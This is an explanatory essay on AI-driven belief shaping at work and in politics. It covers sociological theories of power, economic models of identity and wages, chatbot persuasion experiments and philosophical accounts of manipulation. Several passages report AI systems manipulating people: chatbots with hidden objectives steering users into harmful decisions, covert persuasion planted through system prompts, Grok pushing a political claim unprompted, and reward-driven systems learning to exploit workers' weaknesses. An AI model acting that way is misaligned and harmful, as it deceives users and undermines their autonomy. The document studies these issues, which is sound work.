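# Using AI to shape the beliefs of workers and citizens: manipulation, consent and control

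## Why work and social order depend on belief, and what AI adds

Belief shaping is the deliberate use of any means, honest or not, to change what people believe or want. Employers do it when they tell new staff that the work matters, and governments do it when their schools teach children that the constitution is fair. Both have a practical reason to do it, because much of what they need from people is too small or too hard to observe to pay for or enforce item by item. Conversational AI systems and software that supervises workers now give employers, governments and the companies that own the systems new ways to shape beliefs. People disagree about how well these methods work and when anyone has the right to use them.

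### Payment, force and belief

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *A Comparative Analysis of Complex Organizations*, divided the power that organisations hold over their members into three kinds. Remunerative power works through material rewards such as wages and commissions. A warehouse pays a bonus for every parcel packed above a quota, and a state pays its tax inspectors a salary. Coercive power works through physical sanctions or the threat of them. Guards make inmates work in a prison laundry, and police arrest a driver who ignores a roadblock. Normative power works through esteem, symbols and people's sense of what is right. A nurse stays an hour past the end of her shift because she thinks the patients depend on her, and a shopkeeper declares cash income that no inspector would have found because he thinks the tax is fair. Etzioni wrote that "persuasive, or manipulative, or suggestive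 power" would be a more eloquent name for normative power, but he avoided it only because the words sound like criticism.

The threat of dismissal is hard to classify. Etzioni's definitions would make it remunerative because it withdraws pay, but *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (Minotakis, 2026), a conference paper on software in the workplace, treats the threat of unemployment as a form of coercion. If coercion means force, or threats that remove acceptable alternatives, then the threat of dismissal coerces a worker with no other job in reach but not one with three job offers.

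Organisations usually mix the three means, but Etzioni argued that two kinds of power, applied heavily to the same people, tend to cancel each other out. Force causes resentment, which he gave as one reason traditional prisons have a poor record of rehabilitation. Money can also weaken an appeal to principle. His example is a wartime radio campaign in which Kate Smith sold war bonds by talking only about patriotism and sacrifice, never about sound investment. When the sociologist Robert Merton asked 978 people whether bond buyers should get gifts, half opposed such inducements in principle. Etzioni admitted that the tendency had exceptions and still lacked a satisfactory explanation. If he was right, an employer that tracks every minute of the day may make its workers less receptive to talk of shared purpose.

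### Weber's claim about authority

The German sociologist Max Weber made the best-known argument for the importance of belief in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922). He argued that custom, personal advantage and loyalty are not a reliable basis for a system of command, even together. Normally people also believe that the system is rightful, which Weber called belief in its legitimacy. He concluded from experience that every system of authority tries to cultivate this belief. The belief has three pure forms: trust in the legality of rules and in the lawful authority of those who hold office under them, reverence for tradition, and devotion to an exceptional person. Weber applied the idea to factories as well as states. He observed that workers enter the contract freely but then obey the employer's instructions as commands.

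*Critical Responsiveness* (Rossi 2024) quotes a bolder sentence in which Weber makes a belief the basis of "every kind of willingness to obey". Taken literally, this is too strong, and Weber himself gave exceptions. People fake loyalty when it benefits them, or submit because they are helpless. A ruler with a dependable armed guard can stop even pretending to have a right to rule everyone else. But what the guards think of the ruler still matters, because Weber thought a staff bound to its ruler only by material interest was unstable. So a weaker claim still holds, which is that some people must believe in the ruler's right to rule, but not necessarily the whole public.

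Etzioni thought that sociologists after Weber had taken the point too far. In correcting an older fixation on force and money, they neglected the power that keeps organisations running without anyone thinking it legitimate. But he also noted that people can regard any of the three means as rightful, including a policeman's use of force. Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation* defines the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on *legitimate* physical force. Belief therefore motivates people directly, as with the nurse, and also makes them put up with the pay scale and the police.

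Rossi separates the sociological question of why people put up with others' power from the normative question of whether they should. An ideology, meaning a widely held set of beliefs that helps to sustain a distribution of power, can win full acceptance for a power that people should not accept. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an early analysis of persuasion by AI, gives the example of the divine right of kings, the idea that God had appointed them, which helped to free kings from parliaments and popes.

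### Where an operator can step in

A language model is a program that produces text by calculating what is likely to follow the text it has so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, describes how developers build one. In pre-training, they run huge amounts of text through the program and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it captures the patterns in the text. In post-training, they set how the model behaves by training it on chosen examples, or by rewarding some answers and penalising others, often based on people's ratings. Whoever picks the examples and the ratings influences which positions the model's answers support and which opinions they present as settled. Researchers can also use post-training to make a model more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested eight prompting strategies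 and three post-training methods designed to make models as persuasive as possible. In the study, 76,977 people each talked with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 issues.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language, which an operator gives a chatbot and which users normally do not see. Unlike post-training, it does not require access to the model's weights or a service that offers post-training. A bank that rents a model from a developer might tell the assistant to be polite and stick to banking. An employer could add a sentence telling it to describe the pay freeze sympathetically. According to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), most developers of large models keep their system prompts confidential, and many models carry instructions not to reveal them. Some companies publish theirs, but providers can change a prompt at short notice, so a published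 version may be out of date. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) also found that practice varies widely across the industry. The operator does not need any skill in persuasion either. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, although nobody had told the chatbots which tactics to use.

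Any owner of a chatbot can also try to influence users through the product around the model. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that used several ways of doing this. The researchers built their own chatbot service and assigned 3,160 people to different versions of it. In one version, the system prompt told the chatbot to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. Such openings were rare, so the researchers put an economics story in the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for every group. A second model checked whether each mention of basic income looked forced, and before the user saw a reply, the software deleted any closing paragraph that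 failed the check. Participants who already used another AI system could bring along a summary of their preferences.

Algorithmic management is software that assigns, monitors, rates, pays or disciplines workers in place of a human manager. It may not include a language model. Its operator influences workers by choosing which jobs they see, what counts as good performance and what happens after a refusal, so the operator can use payment and threats as well as belief. Minotakis describes food couriers who wait near popular restaurants and experiment with how many offers to decline, trying to work out rules the company has not told them. The factory workers in Michael Burawoy's study, by contrast, knew their pay rates. When the rules are secret, the operator's choice of what to display strongly influences what workers believe about their pay and prospects.

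### What differs from schools, broadcasts and culture programmes

Institutions shaped belief on a large scale long before AI. Weber observed that the authority of parents and schools extends beyond teaching correct speech to forming character. AI combines features that older methods had only separately.

A chatbot can answer each person's objections in a very large number of conversations at once. A broadcast reaches millions of people but cannot reply to them. A teacher can reply to only one class at a time, and a company that wants staff to discuss its values has to send managers or trainers to meet them in person. A chatbot can also adjust its message for each person. *Artificial Influence* points out that a companion chatbot can fit one sponsor's message to what each user has told it, whereas a celebrity cannot film hundreds of separate advertisements for individual customers.

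AI also changes the cost of influencing people. *Artificial Influence* puts US political advertising in the run-up to the 2020 election at more than $14 billion, and canvassing also needs volunteers. Building a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but an operator can rent one and pay for use instead. The cost that matters to a would-be persuader is the persuasion cost, which is the cost of moving a given share of people to a given opinion. Cheap AI conversations lower it only if people take part in them and change their minds.

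AI also gives its owner more direct control over the message. A ministry relies on thousands of teachers to deliver its curriculum, and a head office relies on managers to deliver its culture programme. Any of these people can soften the message, mock it or refuse to deliver it. A chatbot's operator can change its instructions in every conversation by editing one system prompt. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, lists AI companies among the actors to worry about, partly because some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users.

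The older methods keep some advantages over AI. Pupils have to attend school and broadcasters pick the programme, but chatbot users mostly choose the subject. Teachers and managers also know their audience. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the human persuaders were strangers to the people they addressed, so the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders the audience already trusts. The effects of both AI and human persuasion in that study shrank substantially within months, whereas schooling continues for years.

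An employer may be better placed to shape beliefs than the owner of a public chatbot, because it can make a conversation part of the job. A side test by Velez and colleagues gives a rough idea of the difference this could make. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The participants were volunteers, however, and employees may also feel pressure to please a manager.

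### Proposals, practices and forecasts

Debates about AI and belief often fail to separate three claims: that someone should shape beliefs for a good end, that someone already does, and that stronger AI systems will allow far more of it. Evidence for one claim seldom supports another.

Open proposals to shape people's beliefs go back at least to Plato's noble lie, and *Artificial Influence* contains a cautious modern one. It suggests that because many people in technology companies already worry about AI's effect on public discussion, there may be a chance to improve the information environment. Developers might try to build systems that are honest and avoid abuse, though the paper says this will probably be no easier than encouraging the same conduct in people. Such a proposal needs a moral argument about who may choose the beliefs and whether the people affected have agreed, as well as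 evidence that the method works. There is such evidence for one narrow purpose. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, but these trials don't establish who should decide which theories to target.

Minotakis cites a European Commission estimate that as many as a quarter of companies in the European Union had adopted algorithmic management by 2023, primarily for surveillance and evaluation, with growth of 3 to 6 per cent a year expected after that. Surveys of firms can measure adoption, but they don't show whether the software changes what workers believe or whether managers want it to. Showing that would require internal documents, interviews, and comparisons with similar workers under human managers. Similarly, the Grok chatbot's unprompted talk of "white genocide" in May 2025 proves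 that a chatbot can push a political claim on its users, but not how many of them it convinced.

Amodei forecasts in his essay that much more powerful models, in contact with people for months or years, would probably be capable of "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people into any desired ideology or attitude". He bases this on the romantic attachments and the delusions, sometimes called "AI psychosis", that have already arisen around chatbots. These cases show that the influence can be powerful, but they don't establish what share of a population an operator could sway, or in which direction.

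The field experiment on basic income shows the risk of using persuasion experiments to fill that gap. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued its case moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by only 0.034, and the weekly surveys showed no clear sign of the effect building up. The main obstacle was a lack of opportunities to persuade. Even after the researchers had added their prompts and news stories, 40 per cent of the people assigned to covert persuasion had never been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. Multiplying the effect of a laboratory conversation by the number of chatbot users would therefore give far too large an estimate of the total effect.

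That result does not refute Amodei. It covers one policy over eight weeks, with models available in 2026 and a chatbot instructed to be discreet, while he was writing about much stronger systems that draw on years of contact with a person. Testing a forecast like his requires stating its conditions (which abilities, how much contact, which people) and then measuring the effects repeatedly in ordinary use as the models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the lack of research under realistic conditions among the main gaps in the evidence on AI manipulation, and notes that ethical concerns make such studies hard to run.

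## What workers' beliefs are worth to an employer or a government

An employer that wants careful work can pay more for it or rely on people who would feel bad about doing less. The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton put both methods into one equation, so that one can ask how much money a belief saves and who keeps the savings. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole studied the belief that hard work is rewarded, which matters to whole countries.

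### Pride in place of a bonus

Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, start from the standard economic picture of employment. A firm cannot see how hard a worker tries, only whether revenue turns out high or low. It therefore pays more when revenue is high, and the gap between the two wages has to be big enough to make effort worthwhile. To this they add the worker's view of herself. An insider thinks of herself as part of the firm and believes she should act in its interest. An outsider believes she should do as little as possible. Their formula for a worker's wellbeing is:

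U = ln y − e + I − t|e* − e|

Here y is income, and its logarithm means that each extra dollar matters less than the last. The variable e is effort, I is the satisfaction of being an insider or an outsider, e* is the effort that an ideal member of that group would make, and t is how much it hurts to depart from that ideal. Slacking therefore makes an insider less satisfied, and working hard does the same to an outsider.

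A simpler case shows how this affects pay. Suppose a worker dislikes hard work as much as losing 20, and working hard raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. The firm pays a bonus b on success and nothing on failure, and it cannot fine her. She expects 0.9b − 20 if she works hard and 0.5b if she doesn't, so she works hard only if 0.4b is at least 20. The smallest bonus that meets this condition is 50, and her expected pay is then 45. Now suppose her pride in working hard is worth 8 to her. The bonus has to make up for only the other 12, so it falls to 30 and her expected pay falls to 27, which is 18 less for the same effort.

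The worker used to come out 25 ahead after subtracting the cost of effort. Now she comes out 7 ahead, or 15 if her pride counts in full. Whether to count the feeling depends partly on what kind of feeling it is. A worker who would feel 8 worth of guilt for slacking needs the same bonus of 30, but she gets no pleasure from working hard and only avoids the guilt. Akerlof and Kranton's formula is closer to the guilt case, because an insider works hard to avoid the loss from falling short and gets the pleasure of belonging whether she works hard or not. Resentment raises the bonus needed. If an outsider loses 4 in self-respect by working hard for the firm, the bonus has to rise to 60.

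| Worker's attitude | Bonus | Expected pay | Pay minus cost of effort | The same, counting feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 50 | 45 | 25 | 25 |
| Proud of effort (8) | 30 | 27 | 7 | 15 |
| Guilty about slacking (8) | 30 | 27 | 7 | 7 |
| Resentful of effort (4) | 60 | 54 | 34 | 30 |

Akerlof and Kranton expect firms to invest in identity where effort is hard to observe, where effort matters most at critical moments, and where changing how people see themselves costs the firm little. The army meets all three conditions. Cadets at West Point spend their first day surrendering their clothes and hair and repeating a salute until they get it right, and officers' pay varies much less by rank than pay in companies does. Akerlof and Kranton acknowledge that the pay pattern could have another explanation, since armies cannot hire senior officers from outside and so have to pay well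 at the bottom to attract future generals. Their civilian evidence also illustrates the theory more than it tests it. In a 1991 American survey, 90 per cent of employees said they were proud to work for their organisation, but the answers don't show whether employers had produced the pride or workers had chosen employers they already admired.

The saving is probably much smaller in most jobs than the 40 per cent in the example. De Schouwer, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Work Meaning and Fair Wages*, asked representative samples of Dutch and German people for the lowest wage they would accept for hypothetical jobs. When the job did more good for others, the average wage they asked for fell by 5.5 per cent in the Netherlands and 2.3 per cent in Germany. Fewer than half of the respondents would accept lower pay for such a job, and about a fifth wanted more, apparently because they thought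 more valuable work deserved better pay.

### What the worker could get elsewhere

The arithmetic so far assumes that the worker has no better alternative. With a bonus of 30, the job is worth 15 to her, counting her pride, so she stays only if her best alternative is worth 15 or less. If she could get 20 elsewhere, the firm has to add a fixed payment of 5, and its saving drops from 18 to 13. If she could get 25, the saving drops to 8, which equals the value she puts on her pride. With that alternative, guilt saves the firm nothing, because a worker who only avoids feeling guilty still needs the full 45 to stay.

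In Akerlof and Kranton's model, the firm must match what other employers offer, but identity still saves it money. Insiders accept lower pay because they enjoy belonging. Workers also dislike uncertain pay, so a firm that can manage with smaller bonuses can pay less on average.

However, a worker's decision to stay depends on what she *thinks* she could get elsewhere. *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* (Jäger, Roth and colleagues, 2024) compared the wage changes German workers expected from a move with those of colleagues who had left the same firm involuntarily. Where a move would have changed a worker's wage by 10 per cent, the worker expected a change of only about 1 per cent. People in low-paying firms were therefore too pessimistic. If the worker in the example could get 20 elsewhere but thinks she could get only 10, the firm can skip the extra payment of 5 without inspiring her,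 and perhaps without doing anything at all.

### Why people believe that effort pays

In *Belief in a Just World and Redistributive Politics* (2006), Bénabou and Tirole ask why so many people keep believing that everyone gets what they deserve, even when their own lives give them reasons to doubt it. They quote an interview with Maria, a poor cleaner, who wonders whether executives really earn their salaries, then talks herself out of the thought by supposing that they may have a lot of writing to do.

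The model starts from weak willpower. People plan to study or save, but when the time comes, the effort feels harder than it did in advance. Suppose it feels twice as hard. In the model, a person then does half as much as she had planned. If she believed the return on effort was twice its true size, she would do exactly what she had planned. Any exaggeration short of three times the true return leaves her better off than the truth would. Beyond that, she works so hard that she would be better off knowing the truth. The same equations apply to parents who want their children to work harder at school than the children would choose to.

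Keeping up the belief takes effort, since people have to avoid, explain away or forget evidence against it, or hide that evidence from their children. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on taxes. The benefit of the belief is proportional to the square of the share of earnings a person keeps. At a tax rate of 20 per cent, people keep twice the share they would at 60 per cent, so the belief is worth four times as much to them.

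Taxes, in turn, depend on what voters believe. A poor person who thinks effort pays votes for a lower tax rate than a poor pessimist would, because she expects to become richer and worries more that taxes will discourage productive work. If a fifth of the population is rich, poor pessimists have a majority only while more than 62.5 per cent of people accept the bad news that effort pays little. Below that share, a group that wants lower taxes decides the vote.

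Two otherwise identical societies can therefore settle into different beliefs. In one, taxes are low and most people believe that effort pays, which low taxes make it worthwhile to go on believing. In the other, taxes are high and most people are sceptical, because they would gain little by fooling themselves into thinking that effort pays. Bénabou and Tirole call the first outcome American and the second European. They cite surveys in which 30 per cent of Americans and 54 per cent of Europeans thought that luck, rather than effort or education, determined income. Yet the studies available to them found, on average, no significant difference in social mobility between generations when comparing the United States with European welfare states.

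The optimistic society works harder and produces more, but Bénabou and Tirole leave open whether its poor are better off. The poor receive smaller transfers there, and other people are more likely to blame their poverty on laziness.

A government that wants low taxes and high output benefits from the optimistic belief, and a party that wants a larger welfare state benefits from the sceptical one, but neither necessarily created the belief that helps it. Earlier economists had argued that the wealthy indoctrinated Americans, and that unions and left-wing teachers indoctrinated Europeans. Bénabou and Tirole reply that the same correlations between countries would appear if people welcomed the messages that were useful to them. They point to the Soviet Union, where a monopoly on information could not permanently persuade people of things that daily life contradicted. How far an elite could choose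 public opinion depends on what persuasion costs. Automation may also reduce rulers' need for workers' effort.

### Where the substitution fails

A firm that has cut the bonus to match its workers' pride depends on that pride lasting. With a bonus of 30, the worker in the example gains 12 from trying and needs another 8 from pride to make the effort worthwhile. If she becomes disillusioned and her pride falls to 7, she stops trying, and the chance of success drops from 0.9 to 0.5. A sensible firm would therefore keep some of the saving in reserve.

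Workers' disillusion often starts with money. Bénabou and Tirole quote a banker whose mother had promised that hard work and loyalty would bring success, and who wrote after being laid off, "Apparently, it doesn't always work that way." De Schouwer and colleagues found that German respondents wanted 5.6 per cent more pay for a job that brought the employer additional profit. If workers can see that an appeal to their pride saves the firm money, they may therefore demand the higher wages that the appeal was meant to avoid.

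People also discount encouragement if they know the speaker hides bad news. Suppose there is bad news about effort half of the time, and parents conceal it in four cases out of five. By Bénabou and Tirole's formula, a child who knows this and hears only good things should put the chance that there was no bad news at 56 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent before the parents spoke. A child who doesn't know about the habit believes them completely. The same reasoning would apply to a company whose internal assistant has never criticised it.

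A sense of purpose can also lead people to leave. *Meaning at Work* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2025) studied a multinational that offered a workshop called "Discover Your Purpose" to a random selection from 2,976 white-collar employees. The workshop asked people what gave their lives meaning and whether their job had anything to do with it. Over two years, the control group left at a rate of 13.2 per cent a year, and the invited group's rate was 2.8 percentage points higher. The share of employees performing below standard fell by 2.6 points, about half because weak performers left and half because others improved. The firm's estimated return was still positive, at 3.8 per cent if the improvement lasted one year and at least 72 per cent if it lasted two.

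Ashraf and colleagues compare this kind of meaning to general training, because employees take it with them to their next job. If a nurse would feel the same pride at any hospital, that pride makes all hospital jobs equally more attractive to her, so a hospital that has to compete for her cannot pay her less. A firm that wants to save on wages therefore has a reason to encourage pride in the company rather than in the profession.

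Incentives and supervision can also destroy workers' existing motives. In the table, turning a proud worker into a resentful one doubles expected pay from 27 to 54, so closer monitoring that has this effect would have to bring in more than the extra 27 to be worth it. Akerlof and Kranton describe a group of telephone-switch assemblers whom researchers observed at Western Electric in 1931. The group had its own norm of two switches a day. When an inspector tried to be strict, the workers sabotaged his work, the norm collapsed, and the company had to transfer him. This is only one small group, and strong incentives don't always have this effect. Workers at the manufacturer Lincoln Electric earn piece rates, and one estimate put their productivity at three times that of comparable plants. Akerlof and Kranton suggest that managers there had also made the workers unusually committed insiders,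 so that incentive pay and loyalty reinforced each other.

### Who gains from induced motivation

If only money and effort count, the pride in the first example transfers 18 from the worker to the firm. If pride also counts in full, the worker loses 10 and the firm still gains 18, a net gain of 8. The firm could then leave both sides better off by returning between 10 and 18 of its saving as fixed pay. If it returns nothing, it cuts its labour costs at the worker's expense, even if the pride is sincere and pleasant.

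Counting the pride in full means judging the worker's life by feelings the employer set out to create. Akerlof and Kranton say that West Point aims to change what cadets want, and their model then measures wellbeing by the new wants. That is reasonable for predicting behaviour but weaker as a defence of the practice, because the more thoroughly an employer changes people, the better the result will look by this measure.

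In one case, the worker gains even if we don't count her pride as a benefit. Suppose success is worth 100 to the firm. Effort then brings in an extra 40 on average, which is less than the 45 it would cost to motivate an indifferent worker, so the firm offers her no bonus and she earns nothing. With pride, the cost falls to 27, so the firm offers the bonus and she comes out 7 ahead in money alone. The right comparison is therefore with the job and pay she would otherwise have had, which may not be the same job at a higher wage.

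A false belief can also be valuable to an employer. Hoffman and Burks (2017), in *Worker Overconfidence*, asked 895 newly trained American truck drivers every week to predict how many miles they would drive. The drivers were paid by the mile, yet they kept overestimating for up to two years. On average they overestimated their productivity by roughly a third, and those who expected to drive more miles were less likely to quit. In a simulation based on these data, removing the overconfidence made drivers moderately better off and cut the firm's profits substantially. Drivers answered only 28 per cent of the weekly questions, but correcting for this made little difference to the results. The study gives no evidence that the company caused the overconfidence, but the company had a financial reason not to correct it.

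In the purpose workshop, by contrast, employees worked out for themselves what mattered to them. Some concluded that they should leave, and the share earning a performance bonus rose by 3.4 percentage points. Correct information about pay also makes it easier for people to leave. When Jäger and colleagues told a random group of Germans what similar workers earned, those who raised their estimate of what they could earn elsewhere by 10 percentage points became 2.6 percentage points more likely to say they would quit. The experiment measured intentions in an online survey, so fewer people may actually leave.

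In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a person who exaggerates the rewards of effort to get herself to work has a reason to stop at the point where more work would make her worse off. An employer or a government that profits from the extra work lacks that reason, which is another reason to care about who sets the belief.

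## What makes influence manipulative

An employer that profits from a belief can encourage it in more or less objectionable ways. Showing workers accurate figures and letting them judge is rational persuasion, which is influence through true information and sound reasons that a person can examine and reject. Threatening to dismiss anyone who disagrees may be coercion. Manipulation is a third kind of influence, which works by deceiving, pressuring or bypassing a person's judgement. Philosophers dispute its exact definition. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) reviews about half a dozen competing accounts, including his own, and finds serious objections to all of them.

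Five cases from working life show where the definitions disagree.

- A warehouse's scheduling assistant offers a worker a Saturday shift. Everything it tells her is true, but it waits until the end of a ten-hour day because tired workers accept more often.
- During pay talks, a company chatbot tells staff that orders have fallen by a fifth. This is true, but the chatbot leaves out that profits have risen.
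- A delivery app shows a courier that he has stayed online until ten o'clock on 14 evenings in a row, and warns him that logging off now will reset the count to zero. The count has no effect on his pay.
- An assistant tells a worker who is thinking of joining a union that the dues are $900 a year. The company knows they are $400.
- A worker who wants to finish a certificate signs up with a motivational AI coach. It explains at the start that it will use praise, reminders and stories to keep her studying, and she can switch it off at any time.

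### Bypassing reason

Manipulation can involve a person's reasoning, so defining it as influence that avoids reasoning altogether would be very narrow. That definition draws on the contrast between manipulation and reasoning, and subliminal advertising would be its clearest example if an unnoticed message could make viewers want a Coke, as people imagine. But the worker who hears the false figure for union dues may reason perfectly well from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, exaggeration and emotional blackmail, and none of them bypasses reason completely.

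A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, which is too broad. Smokers may learn nothing new from a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs, yet the picture isn't obviously manipulative. A candidate who dresses up for an interview gives the employer almost no evidence of what he is like on an ordinary day, but few people would call him manipulative.

The philosopher Massimo Renzo takes a position between these two. He thinks a manipulator exploits a person's ability to reason in order to make her respond badly to the reasons she has. This fits the lie about union dues, which works only because the worker cares about money and can do arithmetic. But applying this definition still requires deciding which reasons count. The tired worker has a reason to rest and a reason to earn more, and the definition doesn't settle whether accepting the shift is a bad response.

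### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. The weaknesses include common mental shortcuts and an individual's particular fears or debts. The argument for this view is that people can take an influence into account if they know about it. Their longer paper, *Online Manipulation* (2019), gives the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She can argue that summer shoppers stay out longer, offer overtime pay, or threaten to fire people. Even the threat is open, so the staff know what she is doing and why they give in.

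The definition also separates manipulative nudges from other nudges. A nudge changes how options are presented in order to steer choice, without forbidding anything or changing incentives much. Susser and colleagues think a nutrition label is not manipulative, because it is visible and helps people think. They find it plausible that putting the healthier food at eye level is manipulative, though it may still be justified.

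Guilt trips and nagging are the standard counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim. Susser and colleagues reply that people who openly tempt others or make them feel guilty have usually tried to hide it and failed, so they have only attempted manipulation. That may be true of many guilt trips, but it is less convincing for nagging, which often succeeds without any attempt to hide it. One could call successful nagging coercion instead, but coercion leaves people no acceptable alternative, and the teenager's parents can say no.

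### Trickery

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from its ideal setting. A charity scam does this by leaving out how much of the money goes on salaries. In another of the paper's examples, Jack and Jill are arguing about whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill, truthfully but irrelevantly, that her employer may be planning layoffs, because anxiety will make her easier to bully.

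For Noggle, the ideal is what the *influencer* believes it to be, just as a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. This lets people know whether they are manipulating someone. It also means emotional appeals can be innocent. Someone who vividly describes starving children is not manipulating her listener if she is trying to get him to give their suffering the weight she thinks it deserves.

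The same feature produces strange results when the influencer has terrible ideals. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, imagines a racist school principal who speaks condescendingly to a student because he sincerely thinks she ought to feel afraid and inferior. He also imagines Egon, who believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve Egon. On Noggle's early account, neither manipulates anyone. Nor would a company founder who sincerely believed that employees should think of nothing but the company.

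Trickery also doesn't explain why nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail are manipulative. Parents who buy a phone to stop their child's nagging may believe nothing false, and may be right that a quiet evening is worth the price.

### Pressure

Those tactics all make refusal unpleasant. The bioethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but he agrees in order to stay on good terms. Refusing would be awkward, but he could still do it, so this is not coercion. On this view, manipulation is pressure too weak to count as coercion.

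The lie about union dues is a counterexample, because it puts no pressure on the worker. Most writers who discuss pressure therefore call it only one form of manipulation. But not all pressure is manipulative. A manager who openly offers a bonus for punctuality, for example, also makes lateness more costly. The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed that pressure is manipulative only when it plays on a supposed weakness of the target.

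### Indifference to reasons

*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) describes manipulation as a kind of negligence. On this view, a manipulator chooses a method because it works, not because it shows the other person reasons to do what the manipulator wants. Klenk compares this to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, whereas a liar intends to communicate something false. Iago, who tricks Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful, plans carefully but is negligent in Klenk's sense because he doesn't care whether Othello has good reasons for believing it.

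This account handles nagging better than the hidden-influence view does, because a teenager who nags has usually stopped giving reasons. But it seems to cover too much, including the job candidate who chose his suit to make a good impression rather than to reveal a reason to hire him. The motivational coach raises a similar difficulty if it chooses its stories only by how much studying they produce, since the worker asked for that.

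### Verdicts on the five cases

The table applies each definition to the five cases. The column on bypassing reason uses the strict version, in which the influence works without any deliberation.

| Case | Bypasses reason | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True message timed for tiredness | No | Yes | Yes, if the company expects her to judge worse | No | Yes |
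| True but one-sided account of finances | No | Yes, if staff take it for the full picture | Yes, if the company thinks the profits are relevant | No | Yes, if it chose the facts for their effect |
| Streak counter | No | Only if the courier doesn't see how it works on him | Yes, if the designers think the streak shouldn't matter to him | Yes, mildly | Yes |
| False claim about union dues | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
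| Coach the worker chose | No | No | No | Only if it nags | Only if it selects messages purely by effect |

Under most of the definitions, the lie is manipulative and the coach's influence is not. In the other three cases, the answer often depends on facts that outsiders can't easily see, such as what the designers thought or what the courier noticed. Indifference may be the easiest of these to investigate, because a company's records could show whether it tested messages for how well workers understood the offer or only for how many accepted.

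The streak counter resembles real practices. Susser and colleagues describe how Uber's app told drivers who tried to log off that demand was high, or that they were $10 short of earning $330. The target was arbitrary, and the message relied on people's tendency to fixate on goals. A driver can read the message without realising why he finds it hard to stop.

One response to the disagreement is to say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. This covers more cases but doesn't explain why one word applies to both. In a 2025 book, Noggle suggested that both cause mistakes, because trickery produces a faulty belief, desire or emotion, and pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. This account works well for the courier who knows he should sleep but stays online, but badly for the parents who sensibly buy the phone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open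 whether the explanation of pressure will convince people.

Others have given up on a strict definition. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that influences can be more or less manipulative, depending on how many of the typical features of manipulation they have and how strongly, with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill thinks applied ethicists can often identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether it is objectionable. This seems the most useful approach for employers and regulators. The tired worker can complain about the timing, and the company can defend it or change it, without either having to define manipulation.

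### Systems without intentions

Suppose nobody designed the streak counter to exploit a weakness. The company's software tested thousands of screens, measured how long couriers stayed online after seeing each one, and kept the screens with the longest times. If manipulation requires intent, it's unclear who manipulated the courier.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks the problem into four parts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward in training. Researchers can diagram what affects what and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through a person's mind. In the courier's case, the screen affects his reluctance to stop, which affects his hours online, which determine the reward. The period over which the system collects rewards also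 matters, because a system rewarded only for the next click has less incentive to build a habit in users than one rewarded for months of use.

An incentive doesn't guarantee manipulation, because the system may never discover the rewarded behaviour, and a system without an incentive could still behave manipulatively by chance. Carroll and colleagues therefore also consider intent. In their definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't assume that the system has feelings or consciousness. One possible test is to change the circumstances so that the streak no longer keeps couriers online. If the system switches to another message that does, planning becomes a more plausible explanation than accident. But researchers often can't inspect what a system represents about the world, and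 they haven't agreed on how to measure intent.

Covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them, is also hard to measure. People may misunderstand the system, and asking whether it influenced them can prompt them to say yes. Measuring harm requires comparing the person's situation with what it would have been otherwise. For the courier, that could mean the same app without the counter, a competitor's app or no delivery work at all, and the measured harm may depend on which comparison is used.

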